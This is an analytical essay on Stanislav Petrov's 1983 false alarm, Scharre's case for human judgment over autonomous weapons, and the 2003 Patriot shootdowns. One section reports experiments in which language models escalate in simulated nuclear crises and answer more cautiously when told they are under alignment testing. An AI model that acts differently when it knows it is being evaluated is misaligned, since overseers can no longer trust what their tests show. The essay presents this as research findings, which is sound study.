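# Petrov's 1983 False Alarm in Paul Scharre's Army of None and the Autonomous Weapons Debate

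## What happened in 1983, and how Scharre tells it

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system wrongly reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles at the Soviet Union. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at the system's control centre south of Moscow, judged the warning false and told his superiors so. The public learned of the incident only in the 1990s. It has since become one of the best-known episodes of the Cold War, and people cite it in the debate over how much authority militaries should give to machines.

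Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), a book on autonomous weapons, opens with Petrov. Scharre was a US Army Ranger and served in Afghanistan before becoming a civilian policy analyst at the Pentagon, where he led the group that drafted the department's first policy on autonomy in weapons. The policy does not ban autonomous weapons. He then moved to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The book covers weapons laboratories, past accidents, the laws of war and the campaign for a ban. In it, Scharre favours technology that makes war more precise and humane, as long as people do not give up their judgment to it.

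An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human decision. In the early chapters of *Army of None*, Scharre sorts weapons by where a person stands in the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. A semiautonomous weapon has a human in the loop and cannot fire until a person approves. Most weapons in use when he wrote were of this kind. A supervised autonomous weapon has a human on the loop and fires by itself unless a person stops it. At least thirty countries had such weapons to defend against attacks too fast for people to handle shot by shot. Examples include the American Aegis system on warships and the Patriot, which shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. A fully autonomous weapon has a human out of the loop, meaning that no person can intervene for some period after activation. The Israeli Harpy drone, for example, can search for more than two and a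 half hours, find an enemy radar and destroy it without anyone's approval.

The system in Petrov's bunker detected launches and raised alarms. It was not a weapon, so the three terms fit it only by analogy.

### The night of 26 September

The satellite system, Oko (Russian for "eye"), had entered service in December 1982 to give earlier warning of a missile attack. Soviet ground radars could detect warheads only once they rose over the horizon, perhaps fifteen minutes before impact, as Forden, Podvig and Postol explained in *False alarm, nuclear danger* (2000). Satellites that detected a rocket's hot exhaust soon after launch might extend the warning to thirty minutes.

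Tensions were already high when the alarm came. On 1 September Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people aboard, and the Soviet leadership under Yuri Andropov feared an American first strike.

Petrov described the night many times. In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), he recalled a siren, a red screen with the word "launch" on it, and a reliability reading of "highest" for the alert. About a minute later the siren sounded for a second missile, then a third, fourth and fifth, and the display changed from "launch" to "missile strike". No rule limited how long he could think before reporting, but he knew that every second he took left his leaders with less time.

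Petrov had several reasons to doubt the alarm. Soviet officers expected an American first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, because an attack with five would leave almost the whole Soviet arsenal able to retaliate. The warning system was new, and he knew its faults first-hand because, according to a case study by the London policy institute Chatham House, he had spent several weeks debugging its main computer. The strength of the signal also bothered him, because a detection had to pass 28 or 29 separate checks and he was not sure a real one could have passed them all under that night's conditions.

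Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, describes a step that popular versions tend to leave out. In *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025), he writes that the crew checked the hardware and software and found nothing wrong. Operators could also look at the raw picture from the satellite's sensors, separately from the computer's analysis, and the picture did not confirm a launch.

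None of this made Petrov certain. He told the reporter Shuster that he had put the odds of a real attack at 50-50 and did not want to be the one responsible for starting a third world war. Shuster's 2017 obituary of him, *Stanislav Petrov, the Russian Officer Who Averted a Nuclear War*, includes this account. Petrov called headquarters and reported a malfunction. When nothing had exploded twenty-three minutes later, he knew he had been right.

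Sunlight caused the false alarm. Oko's satellites watched the American missile fields from high over northern Europe, at a grazing angle, so that a rising rocket would stand out against black space. The angle also reduced glare, because sunlight reflected off the ground or low cloud would have to cross a long stretch of atmosphere, which absorbs infrared light at the wavelengths the sensors probably used. Forden and two colleagues offered a guess at how this protection could have failed. The satellite Cosmos 1382, the missile base at Malmstrom in Montana and the sun were almost exactly in line. High clouds over the base would have been above much of the absorbing air, and so close to the equinox they could also have reflected light straight at the sensor instead of scattering it. The computer would have counted another launch as each cloud caught the sun. This explanation agrees with Podvig's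 account of the official inquiry, which blamed software that mishandled the signal in difficult lighting.

### Where the accounts differ

The accounts conflict most over Petrov's own telephone call. The BBC article says both that he decided not to report the launches to his superiors and that he called army headquarters to report a malfunction. Geoffrey Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* says he refused to pass the alert on. But the alarm probably left the bunker without him. Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*, drawing on Petrov's interview with the Washington Post reporter David Hoffman, says that an alert went automatically to the general staff and that Petrov reached his verdict in under five minutes. In 2000, Forden and colleagues thought automatic transmission was possible, since Petrov remembered the general staff calling him for information. Podvig now thinks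 the first alarm likely went through the entire chain of command. The accounts can mostly be reconciled if Petrov withheld his confirmation rather than the alarm itself.

Scharre writes that Petrov called the radar operators and that "puzzlingly" they had detected nothing. Given the timings above, that was to be expected. If radar gave fifteen minutes' warning of a flight of about thirty, a real missile would have stayed below the horizon for roughly the first fifteen minutes, and Petrov made up his mind within five. Radar would have shown nothing by then whether or not the attack was real, so the lack of a detection should not have changed his estimate much, though several accounts list it among his reasons. It became informative only later, when it would have been useful to his superiors.

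Smaller details vary too. The Christian Science Monitor's *US and Russia nukes* reports five launches after the first, for a total of six. Chatham House says poor weather prevented a visual check, while Podvig says the check was made and came back negative. Petrov received a reprimand, by his own account for mistakes in the logbook, and he believed the investigators wanted a scapegoat for a system that others had rushed into service. Such differences are ordinary for an event known largely through one man's recollections, given to reporters years later. No version contradicts the central facts that the computer raised a false alarm and that Petrov called it false.

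Scharre tells the story in about a page, covering the siren, the five launches, the top confidence level, the "funny feeling" and the fifty-fifty odds, and ending with Petrov going with his gut. He writes that humanity escaped thanks to a human "in the loop". He then asks what a machine would have done in Petrov's place, and answers that it would have done whatever its programmers had told it to do, without understanding the consequences. The rest of the book's case for human judgment builds on this contrast between Petrov and a machine.

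Scharre misdescribes Petrov's position in one sentence. As Petrov considers the telephone call, Scharre writes, "If he told Soviet command to fire nuclear missiles, millions would die." A few lines earlier, he correctly says that Petrov's job was to report launches up the chain of command. Petrov had no authority to order a launch, and it was not his role to recommend one. He could tell his superiors whether the warning looked real.

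### Did Petrov save the world?

The popular story depends on the Soviet Union having had a policy of launch on warning, which means firing missiles when sensors report an attack, before any warhead lands. Podvig argues that it had no such policy. Soviet planners considered the idea in the late 1960s but chose to absorb an attack and retaliate with whatever survived. American missiles of the 1970s were not accurate enough to destroy the Soviet force in its silos, so the planners could count on some missiles surviving. The Soviet Union also lacked the far-forward radars that the United States had, and warning would have reached Moscow too late for a sound decision. In the early 1980s the military began preparing to launch while an attack was still under way, but even under that plan the order would normally come only after nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.

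Petrov was also low in the chain of command. His centre reported to the command post of the early-warning army, which reported to the main command centre of the Air Defense Forces, which reported to the General Staff. Only the General Staff could start a response. If it had believed the alarm, its duty officer would have arranged a conference call with the political and military leadership. Under the procedure as Podvig reconstructs it, the most those leaders could then have done was issue a preliminary command. In peacetime the launch systems were physically unable to carry out an order to fire, and a preliminary command would have made them able to. The order to fire was a separate decision. Podvig concludes that people have "somewhat exaggerated" the danger of that night.

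Earlier errors give this some support. In January 1978, while showing the equipment to a visiting party official, the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran a training program without telling anyone. The program displayed a missile attack from China, and the alarm reached every higher command centre, including the General Staff. The early-warning army cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the projected impact, and nobody began the procedure for a retaliatory launch. In the mid-1970s, a technical fault sent an order to go on combat alert to about thirty command centres of the missile forces, and all but one recognised the mistake.

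The case has weaknesses. Podvig himself writes that almost no documents on Soviet nuclear accidents exist, and he works from memoirs, semi-official histories and interviews with people who served in or designed the system. He grants that the system would technically have allowed a launch on warning. The Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control* states that the Soviet system rested on that principle. Chatham House accepts that the posture was probably to launch under attack, but still holds that the alarm could very easily have ended in nuclear war. Forden worries that if the glint had produced hundreds of false launches instead of five, Soviet leaders might have fired by mistake. The Korean airliner case also shows that layers of human assessment can fail. The order to shoot came even though ground controllers could not determine what kind of aircraft it was and the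 pilot behind it reported flashing lights.

Podvig's account of the night is still the more convincing one, in part because it does not depend on doctrine alone. Even if the leadership had been willing to launch on warning, it would have had to act on a report of five missiles from a single new set of satellites, with radar due to contradict that report within about a quarter of an hour. That decision could have gone wrong, and a preliminary command that autumn would have been dangerous in itself. But this is a much weaker claim than that one officer alone prevented the end of the world. In 2000 Podvig and two co-authors called the incident "all but disastrous", so his later judgment does not come from an inclination to play it down.

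He told Korducki for *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (2025) that "nobody would've pressed the button", but he also said that Petrov's decision took "courage and guts". The Soviet military was proud of its computerised warning system, and Petrov, a lieutenant colonel, was telling headquarters that it was wrong. His report helped his superiors reach the right conclusion, though they would probably have reached it without him.

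A narrower version of Scharre's point holds. The computer classified reflected sunlight as a missile attack, at its highest level of confidence, and Petrov recognized the mistake. He drew partly on knowledge the program did not use, about how a nuclear war would probably begin and how far to trust such a new system. The phrase "in the loop" fits him less well. If the alarm went up the chain of command automatically, it did not need Petrov's approval, and he could only send a second message disputing it. In Scharre's strict sense, the people in the loop were the leaders whose order any launch required.

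It also mattered who was on duty. Petrov told the BBC that he was the only officer on his team with a civilian education and that his colleagues "were taught to give and obey orders". He thought anyone else on shift would have raised the alarm. That can't be checked, but American officers faced a comparable test in June 1980, which Podvig reconstructed in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023). A faulty 47-cent chip made displays at several command centres show random numbers of incoming missiles. The officers could see satellite and radar data that showed no attack. The duty controller at Strategic Air Command, which ran the nuclear bombers, still sent crews to their aircraft to start the engines, and it took 33 minutes to close the incident. Three days later the same fault recurred and the crews ran to their aircraft again. People were involved at every step, but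 the checklists they followed didn't cover what to do about a display they did not trust. Podvig concluded that a human in the loop guarantees nothing unless that person can work out, as Petrov did, that nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles.

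## How Scharre argues from Petrov to human judgment

Scharre never sets out his argument as a list of premises. Pieced together from different parts of *Army of None*, it runs roughly as follows:

1. A machine does what its designers programmed it to do, without understanding the consequences.
2. War produces situations that no designer foresaw.
3. In some of these situations, the right choice depends on context the machine lacks and on a grasp of what is at stake.
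4. A person can supply both.
5. So where the stakes are high, a person must be able to refuse.

The argument depends more on the fourth premise than the story of Petrov suggests. The first three show that machines will sometimes fail, but not that a person in the same seat would do better, and the American officers of June 1980 did not do much better. In *Army of None*, Scharre accepts that a fair comparison judges autonomous weapons against war as soldiers actually fight it, with its anger and carelessness, and not against an ideal. The person also has to be willing to disbelieve the machine. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), a paper Scharre wrote with Michael Horowitz and Alexander Velez-Green, credits Petrov with resisting automation bias, or uncritical trust in what an automated system reports. The paper adds that sirens and flashing screens, meant to get an operator's attention, can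 make the bias worse.

### The supporting cases

In the spring of 2004, Scharre's sniper team was hiding on a mountain on the Afghan side of the border with Pakistan when a girl of five or six walked a long, slow loop around the team with two goats. The soldiers later realised that a chirping noise they had heard came from a radio and that she had been reporting their position. Taliban fighters arrived soon after she left. The laws of war set no minimum age for a combatant, and spotting for the enemy counts as taking part in hostilities, so by Scharre's reading the team could lawfully have shot her. When the soldiers discussed the day afterwards, no one brought up shooting her. Scharre writes that a machine instructed to kill lawful combatants would have attacked her.

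Better sensors might have stopped the Soviet satellites from mistaking sunlight for rocket exhaust in Petrov's case, but they would not stop a machine that identifies the girl correctly and applies the law correctly from killing her. A designer could add a rule against shooting children, just as armies often give their soldiers rules stricter than the law. But someone has to think of the rule beforehand, and the next hard case will probably need a different one.

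Another of Scharre's memories from Afghanistan is closer to Petrov's problem because the facts were in doubt. He had a young goat herder in his rifle scope at about seventy-five metres. He couldn't see the man's hands, and he could hear him talking, perhaps into a radio. After a while he realised the man was singing, and he relaxed. A programmer would be unlikely to list singing in advance as evidence that someone is a civilian.

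The case of Vasili Arkhipov comes from the Cuban Missile Crisis. On 27 October 1962, American warships were dropping small signalling charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. The submarine was out of contact with Moscow and carried a nuclear torpedo. By the best-known account, from an officer on board, the captain thought war might already have begun and ordered the crew to ready the torpedo, but Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be travelling on the boat, talked him out of it. The danger came from a person in the loop rather than a computer error, and a second person removed it, so the case supports the fifth premise, that someone must be able to refuse, better than it supports the fourth. It might even support requiring two people to agree.

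On the 80,000 Hours podcast, several years after the book came out, Scharre drew a different lesson from the same crisis. A commander can tell people to defend themselves but not start a war, and they will work out what that means as events unfold. He doubted that AI systems would understand the consequences as people do, and thought that adding a lot of autonomy to such a crisis would make it more brittle, meaning more likely to go badly wrong when something happened that the designers had not foreseen.

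Perimeter, which the Soviet Union brought into service in the mid-1980s, shows how far one government was willing to automate nuclear retaliation. Once leaders had switched it on in a crisis, it looked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and checked whether it still had contact with the General Staff. If it detected explosions and had lost contact, the power to launch passed to a small crew in a protected bunker. People call the system semi-automatic because it did not launch missiles by itself.

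Scharre can cite Perimeter in support of his argument, since even the builders of a doomsday system kept a person at the last step. But Perimeter also complicates the argument. Leaders who trust such a system to retaliate if they are killed have less reason to launch on warning, so some automation could have given an officer like Petrov more time. The crew in the bunker would also have been poorly placed to refuse. Petrov had raw satellite data, a telephone and superiors with their own radars, while the crew would have received the decision only after those links had failed.

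### What the person is for

Later in the book, Scharre describes three roles that humans play in using a weapon. The essential operator does something the weapon needs to work, such as guiding it to the target. The fail-safe stops the weapon when it errs or circumstances change. The moral agent judges whether using force is right, which is a separate question from whether it is lawful or effective. He illustrates all three with a 1999 air strike over Kosovo, which the crew called off because of what looked like a church. The crew was guiding the weapon, reacted to something new, and decided that the target was not worth the risk.

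The division is useful because automation threatens the roles unequally. A bomb that steers itself doesn't need an essential operator, and few people would miss the work. But if the military then removes the crew to save money or time, it also loses the fail-safe and the moral agent, perhaps without having decided to. Petrov acted mainly as a fail-safe, while the sniper team on the mountain acted as moral agents, since nothing had malfunctioned.

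Scharre also thinks a moral agent should bear the burden of killing, whether or not humans make better decisions than machines. Soldiers suffer greatly from the trauma of killing, and he grants that handing the decision to machines would probably reduce suffering overall, but he asks what sort of people we would be if we killed in war and no one felt responsible. He quotes a reply from the law professor Kenneth Anderson, who imagines telling the victims of human error that a more accurate machine would have spared them and that they died for the sake of human dignity. Scharre does not claim to have settled this. A machine with excellent judgment would defeat his argument from error but not his argument from responsibility, so the two need to be kept separate.

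Scharre wants people and machines to work together in teams he calls "centaurs", after the mixed human-computer teams of competitive chess. In an example he gave 80,000 Hours, a drone detects someone holding an object in a dark alley. Software may well become better than people at telling whether the object is a rifle or a rake, because engineers can collect thousands of such images and check the answers. But whether someone with a rifle is an enemy depends on context, such as whether civilians in the area carry guns to protect themselves from thieves, and Scharre would be cautious about leaving that judgment to a machine. Training may help people do their part. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, found that 236 West Point cadets were better than comparable members of the public at judging when to trust an algorithm's advice on identifying targets.

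Teams of this kind need time, and Scharre concedes that people add little when decisions must be made in seconds. He therefore accepts supervised autonomous weapons for defence against missile attacks, though he worries about where this leads. If one side's machines decide faster, even if they decide badly, the other side will feel pressure to follow. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, he compared the result to the "flash crashes" of automated stock trading, except that no one can pause a war the way an exchange suspends trading. His conclusion is therefore narrower than "a human in every loop" and applies where a mistake would be grave and there is time to think. A nuclear warning with minutes to spare only just meets both conditions.

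### An illustration with numbers

The third premise mixes two things, knowing the context and grasping the stakes. A simple calculation separates them. Let p be the chance that the attack is real. Let F be the loss from passing on a false alarm as real, and D the loss from dismissing a real attack. Calling the alarm false is the better choice when

(1 − p) × F > p × D,

which is the same as p < F / (F + D). Petrov put p at 50 per cent. The two probabilities then cancel, and he should call the alarm false if F is larger than D. At even odds the stakes alone decide.

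The numbers here are invented for illustration. If a full nuclear war counts as a loss of 1,000, and a false alarm that Petrov endorses has a 2 per cent chance of causing one, then F is 20. D is harder to judge. Five real missiles would land whatever Petrov said, so D covers only what the leadership loses by having less warning. If D is 5, he should call the alarm false whenever p is below 20/25, or 80 per cent, which includes a p of 50 per cent. If D is 60, the threshold drops to 20/80, or 25 per cent, and at 50 per cent he should pass the alarm on.

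Podvig's correction, that Soviet leaders did not plan to launch on warning, lowers both F and D. F is lower because a false report was less likely to end in war, and D is lower because leaders who mean to retaliate after the explosions lose little from a shorter warning. Petrov's choice could therefore have been right even if he did not save the world.

A program could evaluate the inequality instantly, without feeling any horror at nuclear war, as long as someone had entered a large enough number for F. People would still have to choose those numbers, but they could do so in peacetime, when they had time to argue about them. The difficulty is estimating p, which Petrov lowered to 50 per cent using knowledge the program did not use. Soviet engineers could have written some of that knowledge into the software in 1982, for instance as a rule that treats any small attack as a probable fault.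 But they would have had to think of it first, and such a rule would have encouraged an enemy to launch a small real attack.

So the argument depends more on the second premise than on the first. A machine's lack of understanding matters because people rely on understanding when the rules don't cover a situation. If a machine could handle unforeseen situations in some other way, the argument from error would be much weaker.

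### The objection from language models

In 2018 Scharre wrote that computers fell far short of people in understanding context, and he saw no sign of an advance that would change this. Language models, which are trained on enormous amounts of text, have since made the claim much harder to defend. When asked why a country might appear to launch only five missiles, a language model will readily suggest a sensor fault, and it can describe the consequences of a mistaken retaliation. The first premise also fits language models badly, because nobody specifies in advance how one should respond to a particular alarm.

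In an interview for 80,000 Hours, Luisa Rodriguez asked Scharre whether an AI system might now have enough context to judge as well as Petrov did. "They might, maybe," he answered. "But how reliably would be the question." He pointed out that no one has data on what a real surprise nuclear attack looks like, and that AI systems often do badly in situations outside their training data. No one could check the system's accuracy either. Engineers can drive an autonomous car on real roads and count the accidents, but a military that receives an estimate of a "70% probability" of attack has nothing to compare it with. Any reasons the system offered might not describe how it reached the number. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) similarly warns that a false positive could be devastating when the decisions of neural networks are so hard to explain.

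He also described a precedent from the 1980s, when the Soviet Union built a system called VRYAN to estimate the likelihood of an American surprise attack from indicators such as blood bank stocks and the whereabouts of senior officials. The KGB judged its agents by how much they reported, so they reported a great deal. Much of the data that went into the system was therefore worthless, and a more sophisticated program using the same reports would have had the same problem.

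The reply is good, but it applies to people too. No officer has practised on a real surprise attack either, and nobody can measure how well a given officer would recognise one. People do have a record of false alarms, several of them serious, none of which ended in a launch. That record could also help to test machines, because a military could replay the old alarms to a model and count how many it identified as false. But with no real attacks in the data, the test could not show whether the model would recognise one, and a model that called every alarm false would get a perfect score.

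Scharre's proposal uses this asymmetry. He told 80,000 Hours that he would deliberately train an AI to argue that the alarm is false, rather than ask it how likely an attack was. It might list possible causes for the officers to check, such as a loaded training tape, another country's research rocket or a faulty sensor. Such an adviser can only push p down in the inequality, so its verdict means very little, and its value lies in the list. A suggestion to check the angle of the sun would have been useful on the night of 26 September. The risk is that officers get used to an adviser that always objects and stop listening to it.

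When Rodriguez asked Scharre which single binding rule he would choose, he said he would like the nuclear powers to agree that people will keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have already promised this in some form, according to Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. But a government could automate Petrov's job of judging warnings and still truthfully say that a person decides whether to launch.

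### What the experiments have tested

Researchers have begun to test language models in simulated nuclear crises, and some of the results bear on Scharre's question about reliability. Jensen and colleagues wrote 151 scenarios on nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation, and varied which country the model was advising and how the text framed the danger. They ran every version five times on each of eight models, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of answers, but chose to threaten their use in 8 to 22 per cent, depending on the model.

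The most relevant result here is that the models often changed their answers when given the same prompt again. All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of escalation prompts, and on 24 per cent a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who got a different recommendation each time he asked would be right to distrust the advice. Part of the variation comes from the researchers' use of a setting that makes the models' answers vary, and a military could ask many times and take the majority view. But consistency does not guarantee restraint, since Gemini gave the most consistent answers on escalation and also chose nuclear use most often. The study has no human baseline, so it cannot show that officers would have been more consistent. Recommendations can also depend on language. Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026)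 found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers through 21 crisis games and 329 turns. All three models already have successors. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the stated intention. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

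News coverage made the results sound worse than they were. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) describes the models as threatening nuclear strikes in 95 per cent of scenarios, but Payne's category of signalling also includes alerts and posturing. Three games ended in all-out nuclear war, and a model deliberately chose it in only one. In the other two, a random "accident" turned a lesser move by GPT-5.2 into the maximum. An online critique, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, points out that these accidents happened 46 times and could only escalate a move, by one to three steps. That is a fair complaint about the totals, but it does not explain the models' refusal to concede or the effect of deadlines. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in every game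 with a time limit. A warning officer always has a time limit, so a model that looked cautious in tests without one could behave differently in Petrov's position.

Testing has a further problem that Scharre did not mention but that supports his doubts. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to play a national leader and rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. In half of the 12,800 trials, he added a sentence telling the model that it was being tested for alignment with human values. Average willingness fell from 20.7 to 7.3, and every model's score dropped. The chance of success had the largest influence on 17 of the 20 models without the added sentence, while civilian casualties had the largest influence on 12 with it. A military that tested a model in an obvious drill could therefore conclude that the model is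 more cautious than it would be in a real crisis.

None of these experiments tests whether a model would believe a warning that may be false. Payne's accidents come fairly close, since the other side sees an alarming move and cannot tell whether anyone intended it, but the move did happen. *Age of LLM* (2026), a strategy game in which two models compete with hidden information, includes an early-warning signal for nuclear launches. The signal never went off in the recorded matches, and the paper leaves open whether it would have provoked a counter-launch. A proper test would mix real attacks with false alarms, give the model a second source of data that sometimes contradicts the first, and impose a time limit. It would also have to disguise the Petrov story, because accounts of it are almost certainly in every large model's training data.

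## The Patriot and Aegis cases: when people in the loop got it wrong

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, crews of the American Patriot air-defence system had to judge, as Petrov had, whether warnings of an attack were real. Real missiles were coming in, some of the warnings were false, and the crews had seconds to decide. Within eleven days, Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three men. Scharre presents these shootdowns as the counterpart to Petrov's case because the people in charge of the weapon believed the machine when it was wrong.

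### The two shootdowns

A Patriot battery consists of a radar, launchers and a trailer from which a few soldiers operate them. It can run in manual mode, with a human in the loop, or in auto-fire mode, with a human on the loop. Crews could set the mode separately for each kind of target, and they sometimes used auto-fire against ballistic missiles, which leave very little time to react.

The battery that made the first shootdown found older equipment in the Gulf than it had trained on. The Army then attached it to a battalion with newer equipment that could not exchange data with the old, so the crew had only a radio for communication. A 22-year-old second lieutenant, fresh out of training, was making the decisions. In the early hours of 23 March, a British Tornado jet was descending towards its base in Kuwait. The Patriot's computer misclassified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon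 that homes in on radars and also descends as it approaches.

Identification friend or foe (IFF), a coded signal that aircraft broadcast to friendly radars, should have exposed the error. The Tornado was not broadcasting it, for reasons that remain unclear. The Patriot could not have read it anyway, because nobody had loaded the codes into its computer. The lieutenant asked other units over the radio whether they could see the missile, and none could. With seconds left, she fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

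The next day an American F-16 fired first, destroying another Patriot unit's radar but leaving the crew unharmed. The Army then ordered all units to use manual mode against anti-radiation missiles. It also had them keep their launchers on "standby", so that no launcher could fire until someone switched it to "operate".

On 2 April, a unit on the road to Baghdad detected a ballistic missile that did not exist. Two Patriot radars had probably interfered with each other, because the batteries stood in a line along the highway instead of spreading out as usual. The commander ordered the launchers to "operate". The unit was still in auto-fire mode for ballistic missiles, so two missiles launched immediately. They flew to where the radar had shown the target, homed in on a US Navy F/A-18 nearby and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. His IFF was working, and the Patriot's radar showed his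 jet as an aircraft.

Nobody seems to have meant to shoot. Commanders had put the launchers on standby to get a second look before firing. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, led the Army's review of what had gone wrong. Hawley (2017) writes in *Patriot Wars* that a battalion-level officer gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. The officer did not know, or had forgotten, that the batteries under him were in automatic mode, so taking the launchers off standby caused them to fire.

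Scharre counts nine successful engagements of Iraqi missiles and three fratricides, which makes 25 per cent of engagements fratricides. The third is the incident in which the F-16 fired on the Patriot. Hawley counts only the two shootdowns, or two in eleven (18 per cent). Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties in the first phase of the war, and Patriots shot down about one aircraft per 20,000 sorties. Even a very rare fault could account for a large share of the engagements, because friendly aircraft far outnumbered Iraqi missiles.

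### How far the contrast with Petrov holds

Army investigators found that Patriot crews had a culture of "trusting the system without question". Army researchers called this automation bias, an "unwarranted and uncritical trust in automation". Scharre adds that the operators did not exercise the judgment Petrov had shown. But a few pages earlier he writes that nothing suggested to the lieutenant's crew that the object might be a friendly aircraft. If so, it is hard to see what she should have questioned.

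She did try to check by radio, much as Petrov called the radar operators, and she learned about as little as he did. Petrov's radars could not yet have detected a real missile, and the other Patriots may not have been in a position to detect the one her system reported.

| | Petrov, 1983 | Tornado, 23 March 2003 | F/A-18, 2 April 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | A few minutes | Seconds | Very little, and almost none after the switch to "operate" |
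| Outside information | Raw satellite picture, telephone | Radio only, no data link, no IFF | The jet appeared on radar as an aircraft, but the missile track was false |
| Experience | Had helped to debug the system | Fresh out of training, on unfamiliar equipment | Commander unaware or forgetful of the auto-fire setting |
| Trust in the system | Doubted it as new and faulty | Accepted its classification | Accepted the track, but meant only to prepare |

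Petrov also had less reason than the lieutenant to expect an attack. Nobody had ever launched a nuclear strike on the Soviet Union, and a first strike of only five missiles would have been odd. Iraq was already firing missiles at coalition forces, and the lieutenant's crew had shot one down the night before. Nine of the eleven targets that Patriots fired at were real missiles. An officer who treated every warning with Petrov's scepticism would probably have let some of those through.

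The consequences of waiting also differed. The lieutenant could stop a real missile, while Petrov could not have stopped the five he was warned about. Judging by the F-16 incident, she risked losing a radar and, until the Army replaced it, the protection it gave to nearby troops. That risk might have been worth taking to avoid killing two people, even if the missile was fairly likely to be real. She could hardly have worked that out in a few seconds, but the Army could have done so before the war.

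The most important difference between Petrov and the Patriot lieutenant is what they knew about their systems. Petrov knew his system's faults first-hand. Operational tests had already shown that Patriot could mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, but the Army had neither fixed the problem nor included it in operator training. Had the lieutenant known this, she would have had a reason for doubt much like Petrov's. The charge of uncritical trust therefore fits the Army better than it fits her, and the investigation cleared her.

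Hawley's history of the system supports the same conclusion. A contractor's engineer told him that the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Its designers could accept a high risk of error because they were planning for nuclear war. Patriot operated at lower altitudes, in crowded airspace, and the Army's first guidance told crews not to use automatic mode. That changed after the 1991 Gulf War, in which crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles. The Army was very pleased with itself, despite reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. Hawley urged caution in 1992 without success.

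Scharre writes that the Army found no one at fault in either shootdown. But according to Hawley, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who had ordered the launchers to ready status, because he had not destroyed the missiles in flight. Hawley thought the board was judging in hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

### The opposite mistake

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iranian F-14 fighter and Iran Air Flight 655 took off in quick succession from Bandar Abbas, an airport with both civilian and military traffic. The crew confused the two aircraft on their screens. The airliner was broadcasting its identification signal and flying its normal route, which led towards the ship. The crew radioed several warnings and got no reply. The captain ordered the airliner shot down,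 and all 290 people aboard died.

The Vincennes carried Aegis, the computer system that links a warship's radar to its weapons. Scharre thinks more automation might have helped, because software would not have lost track of an airliner during a gun battle, and a system with well-written rules should not have fired on it. Kahn and colleagues go further and write that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as civilian but the crew rejected the identification. They call this algorithm aversion, which means distrusting a machine too soon. Scharre instead describes an overloaded crew that missed details, but in both accounts the information the crew needed was available on the ship.

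By Kahn and colleagues' account, the Vincennes crew overrode a machine that was right. This is a problem for anyone who concludes from Petrov's decision to override a false alarm that people should doubt machines more. A navy rule requiring a person and the software to agree before a ship fires on an aircraft might have saved the airliner. The same rule would not have saved the Tornado, because the lieutenant and the computer agreed.

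The Navy changed its practices after 1988, and Scharre visited its Aegis training centre in Virginia to see how. A ship's officers write the rules for automatic engagement, which they call doctrine, months before a deployment and for particular threats. Aegis has four settings. In three, a person must act before a missile leaves the ship, and in the fourth, Auto-Special, the system fires by itself. Only the captain can activate doctrine or authorise another officer in writing to do so. When the ship reaches a new area, the crew runs the rules with the weapons disabled to see whether ordinary traffic would trigger an engagement.

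In a simulation, the Aegis crew took less than a minute to fire manually and a few seconds in Auto-Special. Even in that mode, an officer kept a hand on a key that physically cut power to the weapons. He turned it to allow the shot and turned it back as soon as the missile launched. Scharre felt cheated until he realised that the crew did not trust the automation and were not supposed to. The Patriot crews of 2003 had chosen among a few modes whose rules other people had written years earlier. A crew that had rehearsed the way Aegis crews do would have known what "operate" did with auto-fire on.

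### Can an organisation prevent such accidents?

Scharre frames this question with two theories. Charles Perrow's normal accident theory holds that serious accidents are bound to happen in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a tightly coupled system, a fault in one part quickly affects others and leaves people little time to step in. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the chain of failures that started the accident took thirteen seconds. The operators did not notice that a vital valve was shut because a repair tag for another system covered its indicator light. Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) explains the Tornado shootdown in a similar way. The computer's classification, the IFF and the human check all failed together, though any one of them could have prevented it.

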